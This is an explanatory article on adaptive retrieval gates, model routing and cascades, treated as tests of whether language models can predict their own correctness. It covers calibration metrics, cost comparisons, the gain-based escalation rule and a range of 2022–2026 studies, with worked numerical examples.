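# Adaptive retrieval and model routing as tests of language models' self-knowledge

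## Answering, looking it up or asking a larger model

Adaptive retrieval and model routing are methods of deciding, for each question, how much help a language model should get. Without help, a model can draw only on its weights, the numerical values fixed by its training. Many facts are missing from the weights or too faint for the model to produce reliably. Engineers therefore build systems that can let the model answer alone, search for documents and give them to the model to read first, or pass the question to a larger, more expensive model. Help adds expense and delay, and on many questions it changes nothing. To use it only where the model would otherwise fail, an engineer has to estimate beforehand whether the model will fail.

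That estimate concerns what researchers call the model's self-knowledge. A model "knows" the answer to a question if it would answer correctly, and it has self-knowledge to the extent that some score separates the questions it would get right from the ones it would get wrong. The term does not imply awareness here.

### One question, three options

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate its own chance of answering a question correctly. For their example of an obscure question, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the model's estimate was 18%.

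If the system lets the model answer anyway, the model gives a *closed-book answer*, which comes from its weights alone. This is fast and costs almost nothing. When the answer is wrong, the reader often has no sign of it, because the model can name Texas or Wyoming as fluently as Idaho, the right answer.

The system can instead search. When Kadavath and colleagues placed Wikipedia's article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the model's estimate rose to 78%. But they supplied the right article themselves, and a live search may not find it. The search may return a page about another state's hall, a page with the wrong date, or nothing useful, and a misleading page can cause the model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without searching.

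*Escalation* means passing a question from a smaller model to a larger one. The larger model is more likely to have learned an obscure fact in training, but if it hasn't, the wrong answer costs more than it would have from the smaller model.

How much more depends mostly on the length of the answer. In late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the company's range, cost eighty times as much for each. A thousand web searches cost $10, plus the price of the tokens they brought back, and an average web page is about 2,500 tokens. OpenAI charged the same search fee. The table below applies Anthropic's prices to a thousand questions like the rodeo one, assuming 100 tokens of question and instructions and 50 tokens of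 answer for each.

| Option | What the bill covers | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer from Claude Haiku 5.5 | Question and answer | about $0.04 |
| Web search, then Claude Haiku 5.5 | One search, one average page, question and answer | about $10.30 |
| Escalation to Claude Fable 5.2 | Question and answer | about $2.80 |
| Escalation to Claude Fable 5.2 with reasoning | The same, plus 2,000 tokens of reasoning | about $82.80 |

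So asking the large model can be cheaper than searching the web. For a short factual answer it costs roughly a quarter as much, and it becomes more expensive only when the model writes more than about 240 tokens. Models that reason at length before answering easily exceed that. Searching a company's own files is cheaper than searching the web, at $2.50 per thousand calls from OpenAI, which would make retrieval cost roughly the same as a short answer from the large model.

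Delay is also a drawback. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by an independent testing firm, reports a wait of about 232 seconds before the first token of an answer at the model's highest effort setting, which is longer than most people would wait for a minor fact.

### The parts of such a system and how to score them

A *self-knowledge predictor* is any score that estimates whether a model will answer a question correctly without help. The 18% for the rodeo question, or 0.18, is one such score. A *retrieval gate* is the rule for deciding, based on the score, whether to fetch documents before answering. For example, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 fetches documents for any question that scores below 0.5, which includes the rodeo question but not a question that scores 0.9.

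A *router* chooses which model answers a question. A *query-only router* makes that choice from the question alone, before any model answers. In a *cascade*, the small model answers first, and the system calls the large model only if that answer looks unreliable. Given 1,000 questions, a router might send 700 to the small model and 300 to the large one. A cascade that finds 300 first answers unreliable would generate 1,000 answers with the small model and 300 with the large one, but it can inspect an answer before deciding whether to call the large model. The *call rate* is the share of questions that go to the large model or, for a gate, to retrieval. It is 30% in both examples.

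Researchers grade the scores themselves in two main ways. One is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

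*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers: of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, turns the disagreement into a single number. One sorts the answers into N groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence x and the share correct y, and averages the gaps:

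ECE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|

If one group of answers has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and a second group of the same size has a confidence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.3, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, 0.15. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size. When groups differ in size, each gap has to be weighted by the size of its group.

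A score can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving a set of well-calibrated scores ruins their calibration but doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same. If a model gets 60% of questions right, a predictor that outputs 0.6 for every question is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding which questions to look up or send to a larger model.

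Both measures also depend on where the test questions come from. *In-distribution* questions come from the same sources as the predictor's training questions, and *out-of-distribution* questions come from different ones. If a predictor is fitted on 9,000 trivia questions, another 1,000 from the same collection are an in-distribution test, and 1,000 school arithmetic problems are an out-of-distribution test.

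### The trained "probability that I know"

Kadavath and colleagues named the trained score P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They first considered asking the model to state its confidence in words, as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks. They then turned to a *value head*, an extra model output that produces a number instead of the next token.

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. For each one the researchers drew 30 answers from the model, with some randomness in the sampling, and marked them. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which pushed the head towards an output of about two thirds. Training adjusted the whole model along with the head. (A *probe* is a lighter device, a small classifier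 trained on a model's internal activations.)

The label measures how often the model succeeds, which is close to knowledge but not the same. Owain Evans, who commented on the work, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would appear to know the answer about 75% of the time if it picked numbers at random.

On trivia questions held out of training, the 52-billion-parameter predictor was very well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested it on tasks it had not been trained on and compared it with a second predictor trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a story-completion task. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table also gives *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).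 Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Python programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

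The predictor trained on trivia transferred unevenly to other tasks. It ranked arithmetic problems better than trivia, presumably because it is easy to see how hard a sum is. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to everything, whether or not the model got it right, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than if it had always predicted 0.5. Training on four tasks fixed most of this, but mainly because those tasks were then in-distribution. On GSM8K, a fairer test because it was not one of the four, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Transfer improved with model size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

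A further experiment tested whether P(IK) reflected what a particular model knew or only how hard a question was for models in general. The researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text, and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right (650 for the first, 826 for the second). The first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the second got right. The second model's averaged 0.477 on its own set and 0.409 on the first model's. P(IK) was therefore partly specific to the model, but a difference of about 0.06 is small for a router to rely on, since routing improves accuracy on the questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

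P(IK) also changed with text placed beside the question, although its training had included no such text. Relevant Wikipedia articles raised the average score on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. On the mathematics problems, correct hints raised the score and irrelevant hints lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than correct ones, but the models were still "partially fooled". A retrieval system has the same weakness, since a plausible but mistaken document can make the model more confident in a less accurate answer.

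In another test from the same paper, the model proposed an answer and then gave the probability, P(True), that it was correct. These probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples, but poorly calibrated otherwise. A cascade can use this kind of score, but a query-only router cannot because it has no answer to judge.

Nearly all of this work used pretrained models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. In a brief check on a chatbot-style model, calibration looked very poor until the researchers flattened its output probabilities with a single fixed adjustment. They warned that heavier training might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

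Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, so a model that always declines when it does not know scores zero. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates measure willingness to guess, and it might still be possible to extract a good confidence score from the probabilities or activations of a model that guesses freely.

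### From a score to an action

AUROC summarises a predictor's performance over every possible threshold, but a gate or router needs one threshold, chosen using past questions. The LAMBADA result shows how that choice can fail. A gate that searched whenever the score was below 0.5, a sensible setting for trivia, would have sent almost every LAMBADA passage to search, even if the low scores had ranked the passages perfectly.

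The mix of questions also shifts after the threshold is set. Suppose a gate searches on 80% of the questions the model would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right. If the model would miss 30% of incoming questions, the gate searches on 38% of them, and a little over a third of those searches are needless. If easier questions arrive and the model would miss only 10%, the gate searches on 26%, but more than two thirds of the searches are needless. If harder questions arrive and the model would miss 60%, the gate searches on 56% and still lets through wrong answers on 12% of all questions, twice the original share. This example holds the predictor's 80% and 20% rates fixed, but they would probably change too on unfamiliar questions.

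At the rates above, a needless web search wastes about a cent, and a needless escalation with 2,000 tokens of reasoning wastes about eight cents and possibly some minutes. If the gate fails to flag a wrong answer, the reader receives it, which matters much more for a question about drug doses than for a pub quiz. The same predictor, with the same AUROC, can therefore be worth using in one setting and not in the other. Calibrated scores make it easier to set a threshold that reflects the consequences of each error, but even a perfectly calibrated low score indicates only that the model will probably fail without help. It doesn't show whether help would lead to a correct answer.

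Researchers therefore judge these systems by comparing their results with two reference points. The *best single model* baseline sends every question to the model that scored highest on the training data. The *oracle* is a hypothetical system that picks a successful option whenever there is one, so its score is an upper bound. If a small model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a large one answers 75, and at least one of the two is right on 82, then the baseline scores 75 and the oracle 82. A router choosing between the two models can add at most seven correct answers to the baseline, but it can also save computation by sending easy questions to the small model.

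## Checking whether retrieval or escalation has anything to add

Since a self-knowledge predictor estimates only whether the small model will fail, one has to measure separately how often help would succeed. Suppose a small and a large model both answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 660 | 40 |
| Small model wrong | 190 | 110 |

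The small model alone scores 70% and the large one 85%. Escalation changes the outcome on only 230 of the questions, correcting 190 wrong answers and making 40 correct ones wrong. The possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Calls to the large model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 70% |
| Escalate 300 questions at random | 300 | 74.5% |
| Always escalate | 1,000 | 85% |
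| Escalate whenever the small model is wrong (perfect self-knowledge) | 300 | 89% |
| Escalate only when the large model would correct the answer (oracle) | 190 | 89% |

Routing with perfect self-knowledge scores four points higher than using the large model alone, because it keeps the small model's answers to the 40 questions that only the small model gets right. But 110 of its 300 calls to the large model are for questions that neither model can answer.

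On a tighter budget, those 110 questions lower accuracy as well as wasting money. Suppose the system can make only 190 calls and sends the lowest-scoring questions first. The 110 questions the large model can't fix probably score lowest, since they are the hardest. If they do, only 80 calls are left for questions it can fix, and accuracy is 78%. The oracle gets 89% with the same number of calls. The predictor's AUROC is still 1, because every question the small model gets wrong scores below every question it gets right.

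### The gain rule

The quantity to predict is therefore the gain from help, the difference between the two models' chances of being right. The rule is to escalate when

P(large model right) − P(small model right) > c

where c is the price of the call, measured in correct answers. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that no other rule has a lower combined cost of errors and calls. The argument takes one question at a time. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − P(small right). Escalating has an expected cost of 1 − P(large right) + c. Escalation is better when the second sum is smaller, which rearranges to the rule above.

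Setting c requires deciding what a correct answer is worth. Suppose it is worth ten cents. At Anthropic's prices, a short answer from Claude Fable 5.2 costs 0.28 cents, so c is 0.028 and almost any improvement justifies the call. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the call costs about 8.3 cents and c rises to 0.83. The system should then escalate only if the small model is nearly certain to fail and the large one is nearly certain to succeed.

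A small model might have a 30% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. If the large model has a 90% chance on the first and 35% on the second, escalating gains 0.6 and 0.05. On a third question, the small model has a 60% chance and the large one 95%, a gain of 0.35. Escalating the third question therefore helps far more than escalating the second, even though the small model is twice as likely to get the third right. No threshold on the small model's confidence would send the first and third questions to the large model but not the second.

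For a retrieval gate, the two probabilities are the chances of a right answer with and without documents. The gain from retrieval is often negative. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared a 10-billion-parameter model's answers with and without Wikipedia passages. Retrieval helped on average, but it lowered measured answer quality on more than 30% of questions from HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. The quality scores are continuous, so that figure includes some trivial drops. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the *harm rate*, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. It corresponds to the 40 spoiled answers in the example.

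### When the small model's confidence is enough

Most cascades decide whether to escalate a question based only on whether the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this works as well as the gain rule if lower confidence always goes with a larger gain. The simplest case is when the second model is equally likely to be right on every question.

The condition can also hold when the large model finds some questions harder than others, provided its accuracy falls more slowly than the small model's. Suppose the small model has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and the large model 95%, while on a harder question their chances are 50% and 80%. The gain from escalating rises from 0.05 to 0.3, so low confidence is a good reason to escalate. On a third question, where their chances are 20% and 25%, the gain drops back to 0.05, but confidence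 thresholding would escalate this question before the other two.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three ways for the condition to fail, using pairs of image classifiers:

- **A specialist second model.** The first network learned all the categories in ImageNet, a large photo collection. The second learned from all the dog photos but only 2% or 4% of the others. Confidence thresholding sent it difficult pictures of every kind, including many on which it was worse than the first network. A rule that compared both networks' confidence sent it mainly dogs and scored much higher. When the second network had trained on everything, the two rules did about equally well.
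- **Noisy labels.** The researchers assigned random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in another image set. Both networks were then guessing on those categories, and confidence thresholding wasted calls on them. A question with a wrong reference answer would have the same effect in a test of language models.
- **Distribution shift.** In training, half or three quarters of the categories had 50 images each instead of 500, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the rare categories, and the smaller network's confidence did not reflect this.

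A rule that needs the second model's confidence has to call the second model, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. The researchers therefore trained a very small network to predict the gain from the first model's output probabilities. In one version, its training label was +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. Such predictors beat confidence thresholding in all three settings, but they helped little when the second model was a good generalist. If the second model's errors follow no pattern that the first model's output reveals, a gain predictor cannot learn to anticipate them. In a version of the dog experiment where the second network had seen 8% of the other photos, one predictor fitted its training data but failed on new pictures, even though it had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units.

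### How far the two targets diverge in language models

With language models, the condition most often fails because both models find the same questions hard. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this with 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used a form of *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the small model's sampled answers to a question disagree in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.871 for predicting that the small model was wrong, but 0.734 for predicting that the small model was wrong and the large one right. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and a small model's answers disagree just as much on those as on the ones a larger model could solve.

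A formula from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives the size of the effect. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the small and large models. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the score for the small model's correctness, and A₂ the AUROC of *the same score* for the large model's correctness. The advantage of escalating by score over escalating at random, averaged over all call rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

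The second term penalizes a score that also predicts the large model's failures. In the 1,000-question example, a score with perfect self-knowledge has an A₁ of 1. If it ranks the 300 failures in random order, A₂ is about 0.755, and the average advantage is 10.5 − 3.25 = 7.25 percentage points. If it puts the 110 hopeless questions at the bottom, A₁ stays at 1, but A₂ rises to 0.837 and the advantage falls to 6.2 points.

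The penalty can be much larger. Bouchard simulated confidence scores for a pool of eight language models on five benchmarks, keeping A₁ at 0.9. Scores based only on each model's own correctness beat random escalation by 3.2 to 5.7 points. The advantage shrank on every benchmark as he mixed in more of the models' shared difficulty. At the strongest mixture, it ranged from −1.8 to 2.0 points, and an excellent self-knowledge predictor did slightly worse than random escalation on three of the five benchmarks.

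The evidence for training scores directly on the gain is mixed. Bouchard also compared real scores trained to predict the current model's correctness with scores trained to predict the gain from the next model. When the input was an embedding of the question and answer (a list of numbers that represents their content), the gain target improved two-model cascades by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made no difference on the fifth. When the input was a few token probabilities, it added at most 0.6 points. The gain target probably helps more with embeddings because they reveal the topic, which helps predict whether the large model will be correct, while token probabilities mainly reflect the small model's chances. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, an untrained measure of average token uncertainty beat all the trained scores.

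The gap between the two targets appears to be wider for retrieval, where success also depends on what the search engine finds. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) reports that, over 8,837 question-model pairs, models' verbalized uncertainty predicted with an AUROC of only 0.628 whether retrieval would improve the answer. Dado and colleagues found that statistics computed from the question's words, such as how rare they are in the document collection, could not predict the gain at all. Predictors did better when given the retrieved passages, and best when also given the generated answers. They used such predictors to choose between the answers with and without retrieval, which worked better than always using retrieval. But a predictor that needs the passages can only run after the search, so it can prevent retrieval from making an answer worse but can't save the search fee.

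*Return or Revise?* (2026) studies a system that drafts an answer and may then revise it using retrieved evidence. In all three set-ups, predicting the effect of the revision gave better results than predicting whether the draft was correct, with training otherwise matched.

### A case with almost nothing to gain

Even a perfect gain predictor is of little use if one option is nearly always at least as good as the other. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, encountered this problem with models they had fine-tuned on collections of technical and encyclopedic documents. They wanted to use a model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of its output tokens' probabilities, to decide whether to trust its closed-book answer or use retrieval. They fixed their pass criteria before testing, which makes their negative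 results more credible.

The researchers used four models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ranking the closed-book answers by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the model and the documents. The researchers then measured each option on 2,860 questions.

| Model | Closed-book | Always retrieve | Random choice | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 80.9% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
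| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.9% | 84.9% | 80.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.1% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8% | 73.5% | 69.9% | 74.0% |

The oracle beats always retrieving by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions had a right closed-book answer and a wrong answer with retrieval. The result depends somewhat on how the answers are marked, but always retrieving reached 92% to 99.8% of the oracle's accuracy under every marking scheme the researchers tried. When they searched in hindsight for each model's best confidence threshold, it was in every case the one that always retrieved.

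A complete routing policy, which could also decline to answer, was tested only on LLaMA. It met two of its four criteria, and a rule set in advance required all four. On the technical documents, it chose the right option 68.4% of the time, against 80.6% for always retrieving. A better confidence signal might have avoided that loss but could not have produced a worthwhile gain, because even on the 3% of answers where the model was most confident, it was right only 42% of the time, while retrieval was right 81% of the time.

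The possible savings in searches were also limited. By the LLaMA figures, a model with perfect self-knowledge could have skipped only the 7.3% of searches where its closed-book answer was right. A gain oracle could have skipped about 26%, but mostly on questions the model would have got wrong with or without retrieval.

These results apply to a setting that strongly favours retrieval. A language model wrote each question from a passage containing the answer, so a search that found the passage also found the answer. The search put that passage among its top four results for 85% of the technical questions and 96% of the encyclopedic ones. Fine-tuning also taught the models very little of the material, and for two of the five combinations of model and documents, a safeguard undid the fine-tuning entirely. A company searching its own manuals may be in a similar position. Lee and colleagues make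 no claim about questions that need several documents or whose answers are in no document. They found that closed-book answers were also nearly always wrong on questions where the search ranked the right passage low.

### The check to run first

Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the possible gain before building a router, which takes little more than an afternoon of computing. One runs every option on a sample of questions from the system's real traffic, marks the answers, and fills in the four cells of the table at the start of this section's example. The table gives the accuracy of never using help, of always using it, and of the oracle. The most a gate or router could add is the difference between the oracle's accuracy and the better of the other two. Reaching the oracle's accuracy requires a call rate at least as high as the share of questions that the system gets wrong without help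 and right with it.

Pishehvar and colleagues ran this check late and learned how useful it was. On GSM8K the small model scored 37.2%, the large one 48.4% and the oracle 57.2%, so routing could add at most 8.8 points to the large model's score. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems the oracle led the large model by only 2.1 points, so routing could add little there despite a promising AUROC of 0.83. In a pilot run on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, both models were wrong 72% of the time, and there was no question that only the small model got right. They concluded that those questions needed retrieval, not a larger model.

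Sampling can inflate the oracle's score. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a recorded right answer may be luck. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their answers are independent, at least one is right 65% of the time, so a naive oracle scores 65%, while a router that must pick one model in advance can't do better than 10%. The remedy is to sample several answers from each model, estimate its success rate on each question, and define the oracle's choice as the model with the highest rate.

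In a second study, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) did this with 30 answers per model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Two of the three models were strong reasoners that each scored 96.1%. Picking the best model for every problem would have raised that to 97.4%, a gain of 1.27 points, though this estimate may be slightly high because the same answers were used to pick the models and score them. For one pair of models, the score of an oracle based on a single answer from each ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which answers were used, a spread larger than the gain the oracle was meant to measure. Similarly, *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found an apparent oracle gap of 0.113 on 240 geometry problems, where chance alone would have produced 0.096.

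A large gap that survives this correction is still only an upper bound. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that such a gap shows the models are right on different questions, but there may be no rule that can tell in advance which model to ask. A small gap is more conclusive, at least for accuracy, and a few hundred questions are usually enough to find one. If the small model is right and the large one wrong on 4% of questions, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 such cases, give or take three or four. In Lee and colleagues' setting, a sample of that size would probably contain one or none.

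## Building a retrieval gate

A retrieval gate runs before any documents are retrieved, so it can't directly measure how much retrieval would help. It relies instead on a proxy, such as the popularity of the question's subject, the model's past accuracy on similar questions, low probabilities in a draft answer, or the model's activations. Researchers had tried all of these by 2024, and newer gates mostly refine them.

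### Judging by the question alone

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a gate that looks up how famous the question's subject is. They measured fame by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Their test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each asks for one of 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Models did better on famous subjects for almost every kind of fact, and larger models did little better than smaller ones on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least famous subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15% right and the best GPT-3 model got 19%.

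They then gave GPT-3 the top passage from a Wikipedia search. GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the passage, 17% only with it, 10% only without it, and 49% neither way. The passage contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 answered correctly only with the passage, but for 14% of those it answered correctly only without the passage.

The gate searches if the question's subject has fewer page views than a threshold. Each kind of fact has its own threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize the whole system's accuracy on a development set (questions reserved for tuning). Suppose retrieval corrects the model's answers about who directed films with 200 and 3,000 monthly views but spoils its answer for a film with 20,000. The threshold for directors would then fall between 3,000 and 20,000. Page views are therefore a proxy for the model's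 knowledge, but the threshold depends on whether retrieval improves the answers. With a keyword search engine, GPT-3 searched on 40% of the questions, while small models searched on nearly all of them.

Models can often guess certain kinds of fact, for example by inferring a nationality from a name or answering "red" to any question about a colour. The threshold for these questions reflects how well guessing works, not what the model has learned. Page views also measure current fame, so the gate would treat a person who became famous after the model's training as well known. The gate also has to identify the subject and the kind of fact, which is easy with questions generated from templates but harder with real ones. In a second collection that didn't label its subjects, the researchers could match only 82% of the questions to a single Wikidata entry.

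*QuCo-RAG* (2025) replaces page views with counts from the model's training text. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved documents to read.) It searches if the question names something that rarely appears in that text. It also checks each sentence the model writes, and searches if the sentence connects two names that never appear together in the training text. Unlike page views, these counts aren't inflated by recent fame, but two names can appear together for reasons unrelated to the claim. The method also needs the training text or a good substitute for it. Mallen and colleagues had avoided such counts because counting takes massive computation and GPT-3's training text is not public.

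*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) added an option for questions that need several searches in a row, such as "When did the people who captured Malakoff reach the region around Philipsburg?" A small language model with 770 million parameters sorts each question into one of three classes: answer directly (A), search once (B), or alternate between searching and reasoning (C).

No existing questions had such labels, so the researchers generated them automatically. They ran all three strategies on 400 questions from each of six sets and labelled each question with the simplest strategy that answered it correctly. When all three failed, they labelled the question B if its set was designed for questions that need one document, and C if it was designed for questions that need several.

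These labels mix what the model knows with where the question came from. Even with the best strategy for every question, an answering model with 3 billion parameters would have answered only 50% of the test questions. If the training questions were similar, the question set alone determined about half the labels. The set also influenced the other labels, since the model could answer 27% of TriviaQA questions without help but only 3% of those in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by recognising the style of each set. Shrinking the classifier to 60 million parameters lowered its accuracy only from 54.5% to 53.5%, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

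The classifier was worst at deciding whether to retrieve at all, the choice that matters most for a retrieval gate. Of the questions that needed no retrieval (label A), it sent 31% to direct answering, 47% to a single search and 22% to repeated searching. Repeated searching took 27 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds for a single search and 0.35 seconds for a direct answer.

### Using recorded successes and failures

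Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*, built a gate called SKR from the model's record on earlier questions. The model answers each training question twice, once without help and once with three Wikipedia passages. A question counts as known if the unaided answer is at least as good, and as unknown if the answer with passages is better. The researchers discard questions the model gets wrong both times.

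This rule would label 34% of the PopQA questions as known and 17% as unknown, based on GPT-3's results, and discard the other 49%. Labels based on closed-book correctness would instead count all 66% that GPT-3 gets wrong without retrieval as unknown. SKR's labels are closer to what the gate should predict, because they record whether retrieval improved the answer. But they include no examples of questions that the model gets wrong with or without retrieval, so the gate isn't trained to avoid wasting searches on them.

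Wang and colleagues tried four ways of deciding whether to retrieve for a new question. The first ignores the labels and asks the model, "Do you need additional information to answer this question?" The second puts a few labelled questions in the prompt as examples. The third trains a classifier on the labelled questions, based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The fourth uses embeddings to find the most similar training questions and decides from their labels.

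The nearest-neighbour version allows for unequal numbers of known and unknown questions. Let the training set contain m known and n unknown questions, and let ℓ of the new question's k nearest neighbours be known. The gate skips the search if

ℓ / (k − ℓ) ≥ m / n

With 600 known and 300 unknown training questions, the right-hand side is 2. If five of seven neighbours are known, the left-hand side is 2.5 and the model answers directly. If four are known, the left-hand side is 1.33 and the gate triggers a search, even though most of the neighbours are known.

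The researchers then looked only at questions where retrieval changed whether the answer was right, so a coin toss would choose correctly whether to retrieve half the time. The nearest-neighbour version chose correctly on 55% to 78% of them, depending on the question set. Direct prompting sometimes did worse than the coin toss. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, an early OpenAI model called InstructGPT was right on 72% to 73% of the questions it said it could answer, depending on the prompt's wording. Its accuracy on the whole set was 72.6% with worked reasoning and no retrieval, so its replies were almost no help in predicting which questions it would get right.

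One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how the nearest-neighbour gate can succeed for a doubtful reason. The question was whether *In a Roman Osteria* is a 19th-century work of art. Its three nearest neighbours were the same question about other paintings, and InstructGPT had failed on all three without retrieval. It had mistaken *Boulevard des Capucines* for a street and attributed *Bulb Fields* to Mark Rothko. The gate therefore triggered a search, which helped. But the questions were similar mainly because they shared a template. A question about *The Starry Night* in the same form might have had the same neighbours and triggered an unnecessary search.

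### Reading the model's draft

A gate can also let the model begin an answer and check how uncertain it is. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Entropy* measures how widely those probabilities are spread. At position i it is

Hᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is in bits. It is 0 if one token is certain, 1 if two are equally likely, and 2 if four are equally likely. To score a whole answer, a gate can take the mean or the maximum over its tokens. The table shows two invented drafts for the rodeo question. Each has five tokens, counting the full stop.

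| Draft | Entropy of each token, in bits | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is Idaho. | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| That would be Idaho. | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the first draft, four states were equally likely, while in the second only the phrasing was uncertain. A gate that searches when the mean entropy exceeds 0.5 would trigger a search on the second draft but not the first, because the certain tokens around the first draft's "Idaho" lower its mean. A gate that searches when the maximum exceeds 1.5 would trigger a search only on the first. However, a single unusual word can also push the maximum over the threshold, and this is more likely in a long answer.

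Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, built gates from both measures, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model first answers without documents, and a simple classifier uses the entropy to decide whether to accept that answer. The classifier is trained to predict whether the answer contains the reference answer. If it rejects the answer, the system searches and the model answers again.

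That label worked poorly on MuSiQue. The model answered only 10.6% of the questions correctly without searching, so both gates learned to search on practically every question. But always searching scored only 10.0%, and labels based on closed-book answers contain no information about whether searching helps.

*L-RAG* (2026) gives the model a summary to answer from and averages the entropy over only the beginning of the answer. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system retrieves more text. This needs no trained classifier, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a lower one triggers more retrieval.

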